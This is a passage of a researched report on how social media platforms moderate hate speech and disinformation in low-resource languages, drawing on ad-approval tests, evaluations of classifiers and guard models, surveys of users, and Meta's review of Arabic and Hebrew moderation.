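| Ethiopia | Amharic | Hate speech, incitement to violence | 14 | 14 |
| Kenya | Swahili | Hate speech, calls to violence | 10 | 10 |
| Kenya | English | Hate speech, calls to violence | 10 | 10, after edits |
| Norway | Norwegian and English | Hate speech, health disinformation | 12 | 12 |
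| Brazil, first test | Portuguese | Election disinformation | 10 | 10 |
| United States, two attempts | English | Election disinformation | 10 each time | 3, then 2 |
| United States, two attempts | Spanish | Election disinformation | 10 each time | 2, then 5 |

Facebook at first rejected the English ads in Kenya for bad grammar and profanity. Once the campaigners had corrected the grammar and removed the swear words, Facebook approved the ads, even though they still called for violence. In Ethiopia, Meta conceded that the first 12 ads "shouldn't have been approved in the first place". Global Witness then submitted two more, and Facebook approved those as well.

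The American ads in the table contained election disinformation, while those in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya contained hate speech and incitement, so the table does not establish that Facebook enforced its rules almost exclusively in the United States. When Global Witness submitted ads containing death threats against election workers in the United States, Facebook approved 90% of the English ads and 60% of the Spanish ones. Its American record on violent content was therefore not much better than its record in Kenya.

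Brazil and the United States make a fairer comparison, since both tests used election disinformation. The contrast was clearest on YouTube, which rejected every American ad and approved every Brazilian one. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, from the New York University team that worked on the American tests, reports that the two investigations ran simultaneously and used very similar disinformation. This is good evidence that enforcement was weaker in Brazil than in the United States, although the ads were also in different languages.

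Before Ireland's general election of November 2024, Global Witness tested TikTok's moderation of ads in English and Irish. The ads contained false claims about voting, such as that people could vote on Facebook. TikTok approved three of 14 ads in English and eight of 14 in Irish, according to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. The result is consistent with weaker moderation in Irish, but with so few ads, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in eight even if TikTok moderated both languages equally well. Global Witness had also used odd characters and symbols to get past automated checks, Euronews (2024) reported, so the test partly measured how well TikTok detects disguised spelling. TikTok replied that it had rejected most of the ads at the first stage of moderation, according to EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation.

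Platforms can enforce their rules poorly even in rich, English-speaking countries. In a test in Ireland in early 2023, YouTube and TikTok approved all ten ads containing hate speech and Facebook approved eight, according to The Irish Times' *Hateful ads submitted to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube approved by platforms* (2023). Before the European elections of 2024, YouTube caught 14 of 16 disinformation ads in Ireland, but TikTok caught none. Both platforms rejected all the ads in a British test later that year, while YouTube had approved every ad in an earlier Indian test, Global Witness reported. Together, the tests suggest that platforms try hardest where an election has high political stakes for them, above all in the United States, rather than in rich but small markets such as Norway and Ireland.

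The newest test took place in Brazil in August 2026, before the presidential election. Amnesty International submitted 15 ads to Facebook, 14 of which contained electoral disinformation, according to OECD's *Facebook's AI Fails to Block Electoral Disinformation Ads in Brazil* (2026). Facebook accepted more than half. It flagged the others but did not reject them outright for disinformation, according to Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026). This may be an improvement on the first Brazilian test in 2022, when Facebook approved all ten ads, but the ads were different, and Facebook approved only half in a later test that year.

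Companies have objected to this method from the start. After the 2023 Irish test, Meta said that the ads never went live and that it also checks ads after they start running, the Irish Examiner reported. Meta also said that the sample was small and that Global Witness misunderstood how its systems work. TikTok responded similarly to an American test in October 2024, telling Fortune (2024) that it had wrongly approved four ads at the first stage but that none had run. Because the campaigners withdraw their ads, nobody can tell how many the later checks would have stopped. Still, Meta agreed that ads like those in the Irish test should not have passed, and checks made after an ad goes live let some people see it first.

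The ads also don't represent what people typically post. Global Witness campaigner Rosie Sharpe told reporters that the group chose "the worst cases we could think of" for the Ethiopian test, according to Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site. That makes each approval more damning, but a 100% approval rate for these ads does not imply that Facebook leaves up 100% of hateful posts in Amharic. Ten ads from one account are also not ten independent trials, because a platform that notices one may suspend the whole account, as YouTube did in the United States. And since the campaigners submitted few or no harmless ads for comparison, it is unclear from their results whether a platform that rejected the ads recognised disinformation or rejects all political ads.

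### Facebook's own estimates

Facebook's staff had the data to measure removal properly, and in leaked documents some of them estimated that the company removed only a "low-single-digit percent" of the posts that broke its hate-speech rules. This estimate appears in Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021), which summarised reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) put the figure at less than 5% of all hate speech, and contrasted it with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Both numbers could be true, because the 94%, like the detection rates Meta publishes, excludes violations the company missed.

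In an October 2021 reply, Facebook (2021) disputed the conclusion and argued that the right measure was prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half, to 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. It can fall without any removals, because when Facebook's software was not certain enough to delete a post, the company showed it to fewer people instead. This benefits users, who are better off not seeing a hateful post whether or not Facebook deleted it.

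Neither figure is broken down by language, and a worldwide average can hide a serious problem in a language with a small share of views. Suppose a language accounts for 1% of views on a platform, and hate speech makes up 0.5% of those views, compared with 0.05% in other languages. The worldwide figure would rise only to 0.0545%, which still rounds to 0.05%.

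## How well does automated detection work outside English?

Platforms do not publish how accurate their classifiers are in each language, so researchers mostly test tools that are open to the public. A platform's own tools may be better, because they can also draw on user reports, an account's history and the conversation around a post. But most labelled examples of abuse are in English, which is a problem for the companies as well as the researchers.

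### Covering a language with few labelled examples

Around 2018, social media companies generally trained a separate classifier for each language and each type of harmful content, according to *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023). Each classifier needed a new set of labelled posts. By 2023, many companies had switched to multilingual language models, which learn from text in dozens of languages at once. Meta said its model XLM-R could detect harmful content in more than 100 languages.

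Developers first train a detection model on a huge amount of ordinary text, so that it learns which words tend to occur together. They then train it further on posts, often mainly in English, that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It can then score posts in languages for which it has seen few or no labelled examples.

Multilingual language models work by linking words across languages. In an example from Nicholas and Bhatia, a model can connect the Turkish words for rain (yağmur) and umbrella (şemsiye) through their English equivalents, even if the two never appear together in the Turkish text it was trained on. But the model also carries English associations into other languages. In English a dove suggests peace, but Basque speakers often use their word for dove, uso, as a homophobic insult. A model trained mostly on English could easily miss the insult.

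How much accuracy a classifier loses in a new language depends heavily on the languages involved. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained 14 copies of one model, each on hate speech data in a different language, and tested every copy on all 14 languages. They scored the copies using F1, which combines precision and recall. The copy trained on English scored 96 on English, 78 on French and 69 on German. The copy trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic, which is worse than guessing, since about half of the Arabic test posts were hateful.

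They also trained one model on all 14 languages, and others on small groups of languages, such as Urdu, Hindi and Bengali, where a model trained on one had worked well on the others.

| Language of the test posts | Trained on that language only | Trained on all 14 languages | Trained on its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 93 |
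| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |

Combining posts from all the languages improved detection slightly in English and Spanish but made it much worse in Hindi, Bengali, Persian and Malay. One possible reason is that the pool contained about 9,000 English posts but only about 2,000 Persian ones. When the researchers used the same number of posts from every language, Hindi recovered most of its loss, but Persian and Malay barely improved. Combining smaller groups of languages worked better for almost every language. The researchers chose those groups using earlier results on the same data, which probably makes the groups look slightly better than they are, though two other models showed the same pattern.

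English was often not the best language to train on for detection in another language. A copy of the model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, only a point below the copy trained on Persian. Transfer tended to work better between languages with similar grammar and structure, but the correlation of 0.46 leaves much unexplained, and Indonesian and Persian are not related. Bokaei and colleagues suspect from reading examples that shared religious and political themes help, but they did not measure this.

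Classifiers trained in one language were best at detecting abuse in another when it was crude. A classifier trained on Spanish recognised blunt Chinese insults against feminists but missed a comment that the Yang family had ruined a Tang emperor's reputation, a historical allusion used to belittle women. Classifiers trained on Korean did much better with comments like this.

### Translating first

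The alternative is to translate a post into English and run an English classifier on the result, which requires no labelled posts in the original language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this on toxic posts in 17 languages. It measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen toxic post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

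Translating posts into English before classifying them worked better than the best available classifier in 13 of 16 languages when that classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, such as news comments instead of tweets. When the classifier had been trained on the same kind of posts in the same language, translation worked better in only three of seven. Labelled local data is therefore usually better, but translation is a good substitute when a company has none.

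Translation helped less in languages with less text online, where companies are most likely to need it. The language models used as translators also sometimes refused to translate abusive posts, because their developers had trained them to avoid harmful content. Extra training on translation reduced the refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

A translation can also mislead a person. Lien and Vishwanath (2025), in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, used four borderline Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, along with the English versions Facebook had produced with Google Translate. One post told somebody to go and die, but the English version read only "Monkey". The post's writer had apparently spelled out a spoken curse with characters chosen for their sound, and the first of those characters means "monkey".

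The researchers showed the original posts to 88 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and the translations to 175 people in the United States, and asked whether each post broke typical platform rules. For three of the four posts, including "Monkey", the Mandarin readers were more likely to see a violation. For the fourth, a comment about fans that was translated as "Die loyal fans", the English readers were more likely to see one. The differences were statistically significant for three posts and went in both directions, so a moderator who relied on these translations could have left up abuse and removed something harmless.

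Four posts, chosen because they were borderline, can't show how often this happens. The Americans never saw an accurate translation, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between Taiwanese and American readers rather than from Google's mistakes. Mandarin is one of the best-resourced languages, so translation software is likely to do worse on most of the languages that Meta's language-agnostic reviewers handle.

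### Spelling, script and dialect

All of these methods depend on the software being able to interpret the text. A language model splits text into pieces from a fixed list, which its developers build from the letter sequences that occur most often in the training text. English dominates that text, so a common English word is usually a single piece, while a long Tamil word may break into many fragments that mean nothing on their own. A misspelling or an unusual suffix can change all of those fragments.

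Hindi and Bangla speakers, like Tamil speakers, commonly type in Latin letters and code-switch, which makes this worse. Such writing has no standard spelling, and developers often leave it out of the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model (a language model trained to judge whether text is harmful, usually in conversations with a chatbot) that covers 46 languages. Its developers wrote the harmful and harmless examples in English and had other models translate them, with instructions to write Hindi only in Devanagari script, never in Latin letters. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that the work on two other multilingual guard models, PolyGuard and CultureGuard, does not directly study romanised Bangla or Bangla mixed with English. A tool can therefore list a language as supported even though it was trained on almost no text written the way many people type it.

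Dialects cause similar problems. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists uneven accuracy across scripts and dialects among the main weaknesses of multilingual classifiers, and adds that classifiers also pick up the biases of the people who label their data. As *TWGuard* (2026) observes, researchers usually test guard models by language and not by place. Standard tests can therefore hide these problems, and a good score in Chinese may not hold in Taiwan.

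### Accuracy on ordinary posts

Most published accuracy figures come from datasets that contain far more hate speech than a real feed, often because researchers searched for it. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead tested classifiers on 240,000 tweets sampled at random from the September 2022 day that the removal audit also used. They tried popular open classifiers, two small general-purpose language models and Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is.

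They measured average precision, which summarises the share of flagged tweets that are hateful as a tool's threshold drops and it catches more of the hate. A perfect tool scores 100%. Ranking tweets at random would score about the share of all tweets that are hateful, usually well under 1%.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), the audit that also measured removals, repeated the test with larger samples and a narrower definition of hate. HateDay had counted attacks on political groups as hate, such as calling a party's supporters vermin, but the audit followed Twitter's own policy and left them out. The table shows the best tool for each language in each test. The last column is calculated from the audit's counts of hateful tweets.

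| Average precision of the best tool | Academic datasets | HateDay | 2026 audit | Random ranking in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 26% | 10% | 8% | 0.3% |
| English | 59% | 10% | 11% | 0.2% |
| French | 40% | 38% | 31% | 0.6% |
| German | 64% | 19% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Indonesian | 90% | 11% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Portuguese | 31% | 15% | 21% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 55% | 34% | 28% | 0.3% |
| Turkish | 45% | 7% | 2% | 0.5% |

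The Indonesian result is the strongest evidence against trusting accuracy figures from academic datasets, because the best tool scored 90% on those datasets but 11% on ordinary tweets. Hate speech is rarer in real feeds, which explains part of any such drop, but platforms have to detect it under those conditions.

In HateDay, detection scores averaged 23% across the five European languages and 9% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, the three lowest-scoring languages. Turkish scored 2%, compared with 31% for French. Hateful tweets were nearly as common in Turkish as in French, so their rarity can't explain the gap. The best tool for Turkish in the audit was Perspective API, which does not officially support the language.

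English scored well below French and Spanish in both tests, although it has more labelled data than any other language. HateDay attributes this to training data that covers the wrong targets. Much of the hate in English tweets was political, while academic datasets concentrate on other targets. Across the eight languages and four countries, tools did better where the targets in the datasets resembled those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with accuracy.

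The best tool scored 43% on tweets from India and only 12% on tweets from the United States. This may be because religious hate, which researchers have studied extensively, made up 41% of all hate in the Indian sample.

Political hate can't be the whole reason, because the audit excluded it and English still scored only 11%. Hateful tweets were about three times as common in French as in English, which makes a high score easier to reach in French. They were even rarer in Portuguese than in English, and Portuguese scored 21%, but that figure is based on only 32 hateful tweets. With samples this small, a difference of a few points between two languages means very little. The low scores for Turkish and the high scores for French and Spanish are harder to attribute to small samples.

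### Good at ranking, bad at deciding

The same tools are much more useful for choosing what moderators review than for removing tweets automatically. In the audit, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Suppose 2,900 of every million tweets are hateful, which is the average across the eight languages. The top 3.2% of a million tweets is 32,000, and about 1,450 of those are hateful. Removing all 32,000 automatically would take down 21 other tweets for every hateful one. If moderators read them instead, they would find about half of the hateful tweets while reading about one tweet in 31.

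Many of the wrongly flagged tweets are rude but not hateful. They contain the same swear words as hate speech and are far more common than it. They made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores in the audit. The tools also flag people who quote hate to object to it. One high-scoring tweet in HateDay asked whether a certain political scientist was the one who had called Ukrainians subhuman.

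Tonneau and colleagues estimated that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets. In Turkish, reviewing 10% would catch only about 40%.

In the audit, Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in late 2025. They gave it a definition of hate speech and asked whether each tweet met it. The model caught a large share of the hateful tweets but flagged so many others that its precision was very low. The researchers conclude that it could not moderate tweets automatically either.

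That may slightly understate how well GPT-5.1 can perform, because its instructions used a broader definition than the human labellers did. The definition included age, disability and caste, as well as "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, so some of the tweets it flagged may have fitted its instructions but not the labels. The model also had no examples to learn from and no information about the author or conversation. A platform could change all of that, and newer models are now available.

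### Hateful sentences and harmless look-alikes

Random samples contain too few hateful posts to show exactly what a tool misunderstands, so researchers also write sentences to test particular difficulties. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages using two public collections of such test sentences, HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences.

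For each language, the test compares about 140 hateful sentences that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults with several hundred harmless sentences that look more like hate, such as ones that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, say the opposite of one, or swear for emphasis. It compares the two groups as a whole, because the sentences are not matched in pairs that differ by a single word.

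The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier based on XLM-R, and three guard models (PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard). The researchers again used AUC to measure how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. For comparison, they calculated how accurately individual native speakers had labelled the same sentences, weighting accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences equally. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures. The table shows six of the eleven languages and omits the word list, which scored between 0.43 and 0.53 in all eleven.

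| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

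In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, but these results reflect the French sentences more than the guard models' ability, because the native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful. The fourth exception was PolyGuard in Dutch.

The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages, where the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic and romanised Hindi they hardly improved and scored little better than guessing, although PolyGuard's training data included both Arabic and Hindi. The gap between the best and worst language therefore grew from 0.20 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 with the larger one, and was 0.33 with PolyGuard.

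The gap shrank among the other nine languages. The small Qwen3Guard's scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, while the range was only 0.77 to 0.84 for the larger one, which did as well in Dutch as in English. Better models seem to be closing the gap for Mandarin and the European languages, but not for Arabic or romanised Hindi.

Arabic and Hindi speakers would mostly experience weaker detection as missed abuse. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi. It also flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, so an auditor who counted only wrongful flags would conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best.

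Sabadin and colleagues also point out that PolyGuard's Arabic results were the worst of any language on one type of error and nearly the worst on the other. In Arabic, it flagged 69% of harmless sentences and missed 16% of hateful ones, compared with 61% and under 1% in English. Only the gap in missed hate is solid evidence, because the researchers' own test found that the differences in wrongful flags between languages could be due to chance.

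All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and the paper argues for the kind of approach the company works on. They tested no commercial service, including their own, and published their code and results. The guard models are designed to check requests to a chatbot, so they were used for a task outside their intended purpose. None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the usual sense, and the Hindi results apply only to Hindi in Latin letters.

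### Newer models and more languages

Developers now claim much wider language coverage for their guard models than they did a few years ago. PolyGuard's developers trained it on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119. HaloGuard's 46 languages include Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Igbo. Meta did not support Igbo for routine review when it missed the Nigerian video. Most of this growth relies on machine translation of English examples, which is cheap but cannot add local slurs and allusions missing from the English data.

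Tests show that some of these models flag far too little. *SingGuard* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on two multilingual collections of harmful requests and toxic text. In both, about 95% of what it flagged was harmful, but it caught only 58% of the harmful items in one and 29% in the other. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages and cultures, found that guard models of every type scored highest in English. The best model had an F1 score of almost 99 in English but did not score as high in the African languages.

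There is also good evidence of progress. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on examples adapted to several Indian languages. The model consistently outperformed CultureGuard, the earlier multilingual model it builds on, and lost only a little accuracy in Assamese, Dogri and Nepali, which were not in its training data. All three belong to the same branch of languages as Hindi and Bengali, so this fits the finding by Bokaei and colleagues that training data in one language improves detection in related ones. The result suggests that a company could protect speakers of many small Indian languages reasonably well without labelling thousands of posts in each, at least against fairly explicit harm.

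Translation is improving too, which should make the translate-first approach more useful. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested recent models by having them translate text through a series of languages and back. On one set of scores, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 for high-resource languages and 91.6 for medium-resource ones, so that gap has almost closed. Its average for low-resource languages was still only 79.4, and the next-best model scored 64.4. A platform using the best model would therefore do much better in these languages than one using a cheaper alternative.

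It is harder to tell whether general-purpose models are catching up at judging harmful posts in low-resource languages, because researchers seldom focus on those languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models to evaluate text in several languages. Only eight of the papers tested at least as many low-resource languages as other languages, and six of those eight focused mainly on South Asia.

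## Why are harmless posts in these languages removed?

Poor detection leaves a lot of abuse online, but many people who post in low-resource languages also say that platforms remove their harmless posts. The broadest evidence comes from Elswah and colleagues' study of Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users between April 2024 and March 2025 and interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and campaigners.

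| Language | Countries | Respondents | Reported a removal or restriction | A main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 57.8% | To silence my opinion |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42.2% | Political reasons |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41.4% | Political reasons |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22.4% | I broke the rules |

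These shares include every removal that respondents remembered, justified or not. Nobody checked the posts, and the survey had no comparison group of people who post mainly in English, so it can't establish how often platforms are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often in Tamil than in English. Frequent users also have more posts that could be removed than most people. Local digital rights groups distributed the survey, and their contacts probably include unusually many activists.

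All four languages are low-resource, so a shortage of data can't by itself explain why Tamil speakers reported removals two and a half times as often as Kiswahili speakers. The gap of 35 percentage points is too wide to be chance, though it may partly reflect differences in whom each local group reached. Politics is another possible explanation. Most of the Tamil speakers who reported removals said the posts were political, and North Africans told the researchers that their posts about the war in Gaza were often removed.

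### Unfamiliar dialects and missing originals

Moderators in North Africa review posts from anywhere in the Arab world. For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed six current and former Arabic-language moderators, one of whom blamed most mistakes on reviewers not understanding the language. New recruits take a test on Arabic dialects, but moderators said it was easy to pass. A TikTok moderator had between 20 seconds and a minute to decide on each video, which left little time to look up an unfamiliar word.

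The same word can be harmless in one country and risky in another. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, according to Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*. Outsourcing firms in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review Kiswahili posts from across East Africa. A moderator who was unsure about a Tanzanian post could ask the quality analyst who checked their work, but the analyst was Kenyan too. A moderator who guessed wrong could lose marks. If neither of them knew the Tanzanian meaning, a wrongful removal could pass as correct and end up in the data that trains the classifier. (JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has people from each country review that country's posts.)

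Kiswahili speakers nevertheless reported the fewest removals of the four groups, so unfamiliar dialects can't be the whole explanation.

Some reviewers never see the original text. Staff at American companies told Bhatia and Elswah that the companies' systems sometimes translate Tamil posts into English automatically, without showing the reviewer what the original language was. Even companies that employ Tamil speakers do not always give them Tamil posts to review. One company representative told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Moderators also learn the rules mainly from Western examples, such as posts on the pages of American celebrities.

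TikTok's regional rules avoid some of these problems but create others. Moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but not if it came from Tunisia. TikTok also allowed videos of khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania. Moderators said they often forgot which rules applied where. But better training would not keep the Gulf video up, because a moderator who removes it is following the rules.

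### Banned names and symbols

Platforms ban support for groups they class as dangerous, and they can also remove posts that only mention one. Tamil speakers described many examples involving the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), an armed separatist group that Sri Lanka's army defeated in 2009. One academic had posts of newspaper clippings from the 1980s removed. Others said platforms removed photographs of shopfronts with the name Prabhakaran, a common Tamil name that was also the name of the LTTE's leader. Facebook and Instagram took down the accounts of a news site, the Tamil Guardian, after it reported on the LTTE.

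Some of these removals are not obvious mistakes. One removed photograph showed two friends holding gloriosa lilies, with the words "We remember and resist". The lily is a symbol of Tamil nationalism that many people associate with the LTTE, and the friends posted the photograph around the time of an annual commemoration. Even a moderator who knew Tamil politics well might have hesitated over it.

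Content creators in North Africa told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), an ordinary religious phrase that people use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody familiar with the phrase was present when the company trained its model. The researcher was guessing, but the speed suggests that software hid the comments.

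### Reports and appeals

User reports can make these errors worse. In mass reporting, a group reports the same post or account until the platform removes it. Some North African users do this to get rid of harassers the platform has ignored, but the same tactic works against someone whose opinions the group dislikes. A former moderator in India said that posts critical of the government are reported as spam and then removed. The study relies on people's accounts for this and does not show how many reports a removal takes or whether a moderator looks at the post first.

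A Tamil journalist who reported death threats written in Tamil told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms found no violation. When the journalist posted screenshots of abusive messages to expose them, a platform removed the screenshots.

People whose posts are removed often can't tell why. The notice may say only that the post "goes against community guidelines", which gives the user little to argue against in an appeal. In North Africa, civil society groups pass complaints directly to the companies, but campaigners said a reply can take months.

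### Altered spellings

Many users have stopped relying on appeals and try to avoid detection instead. People writing in Arabic leave out the dots that distinguish some letters, add spaces inside words or replace letters with numbers. Readers can still follow the text, but software may fail to recognize the words. Many people post a watermelon emoji in place of the Palestinian flag. Tamil speakers insert asterisks, swap letters around, and blur or crop symbols in photographs from the civil war.

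A company researcher told Elswah that platforms keep retraining their models, so users have to keep inventing new spellings. People who post abuse also disguise their spelling. An LGBTQ+ activist in the Tamil study said harassers typed asterisks to escape moderation. A platform that learns to read disguised spelling will therefore catch more abuse, but also more of the harmless posts that people had disguised.

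The Quechua speakers who avoid removals by posting in Quechua instead of Spanish also get less protection from abuse. Thakur (2026) analysed comments about Quechua women influencers on TikTok and YouTube and found that the platforms' safety systems failed to protect the women from abuse.

Users also suspect platforms of hiding posts without removing them, a practice often called shadowbanning. A Moroccan creator said that about 20,000 people usually watched their Instagram stories, but barely 1,000 watched those that mentioned Palestine. Platforms can do this. A TikTok moderator, for example, described a "hard to find" label that keeps a video out of search results. But one creator's figures aren't enough to establish what caused the drop, and Meta had announced by early 2024 that Instagram would stop proactively recommending political content.

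### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

The evidence on Arabic is better because Meta let an outside firm examine its internal data. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into rocket attacks on Israel by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. The Oversight Board later asked Meta to have an independent body check whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, which reviewed data and individual cases, interviewed staff and users, and published its findings in September 2022.

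BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones in proportion to the number of users. Meta seemed to have left up more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew than in Arabic, but both kinds of error occurred in both languages. Meta also left up praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis, and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

Part of the reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software flagged far more Arabic posts. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, because that dialect is less common and the classifier had learned from the decisions of moderators who may not have understood it. Hebrew moderators mostly knew both the language and the local context, but Meta had lost some of them in the weeks before the crisis. Meta's greater use of automation on Arabic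 posts thus led to more wrongful removals for Arabic speakers. A classifier can make moderation worse for a language's speakers if nobody checks how well it works in their dialect.

Meta's rules on terrorism also affected Palestinians more than Israelis. American law forbids companies to give "material support" to groups on the government's terrorism list, and such lists around the world focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Meta banned praise of these groups, even for their work as a government, so someone in Gaza could break the rules by praising a public service run by Hamas. Meta also punished such violations more severely than hate speech or incitement.

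The crisis made mistakes more common and more harmful. On peak days Meta had up to ten times as many cases as usual and too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to handle them. Each wrongful removal could also add a "strike" to the user's account, and strikes made an account's posts less visible. Users who did not bother to appeal, or did not know how, kept the strike.

One error led Meta to hide the hashtag for a whole topic, #AlAqsa, from search results. An employee of an outsourcing firm added it to Meta's list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Instagram and Facebook users had been using the hashtag to post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier.

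BSR published no error rates because it judged the internal data not good enough to disclose. It also had no figures for how many posts in each language broke the rules. Both gaps affect how the main finding can be interpreted. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts for every 100,000 Arabic-speaking users and 200 for every 100,000 Hebrew-speaking users, and one removal in ten is wrong in each language. Arabic speakers would have five times as many posts wrongly removed per person, even though Meta's decisions were equally accurate in both languages. The review gives good reasons to think that decisions in Arabic were also less accurate, but it doesn't measure the difference.

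### The word "shaheed"

Some of the harmless Arabic posts that Meta removed did break its rules, because the rules covered an ordinary word, "shaheed", which is usually translated as "martyr". Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board how it should treat the word when people used it for someone on its list of dangerous individuals. At the time, it treated every such use as praise and removed the post. Meta thought the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, according to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*.

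The Board's opinion, published on 26 March 2024, called for an end to the blanket ban (MediaNama, 2024). The word has several meanings, and people also use it in news reports, academic discussion and human rights debates, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta’s most-moderated word*. Under the old rule, a journalist who used the customary word to report a militant's death committed the same violation as someone who celebrated the militant's attacks.

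CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, objected in *Shaheed* that a looser rule would let prohibited content stay up. That risk is real, because a moderator or a program applying a blanket ban only has to recognise the word and the name, while a narrower rule requires them to understand the rest of the post. That is hard for a moderator who doesn't know the dialect.

The opinion did not bind Meta, but the company adopted much of it. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* describes a narrower approach, under which the company still removes posts that combine the word with other rule-breaking content or with signals of violence that the Board listed. In its initial assessment, Meta judged that this approach caught the most harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately.

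### What Meta changed after the review

BSR made 21 recommendations. According to Lawfare, Meta at first agreed to carry out ten fully and four partly, and to study six more. It declined to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media, saying it would rely on its own lawyers.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as "fully implemented". But four of the 16 describe things Meta had already done by September 2022, and its definition of "complete" includes commitments to carry out only part of a recommendation. Meta also said that none of its actions amounted to accepting the review's findings.

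Meta made the most relevant change in November 2024, more than two years after the review, when it launched a system that identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors, especially with the most serious content, but did not include error rates from before or after the launch in its update. It would be fairly easy to test the system by having native speakers of each dialect check a random sample of decisions.

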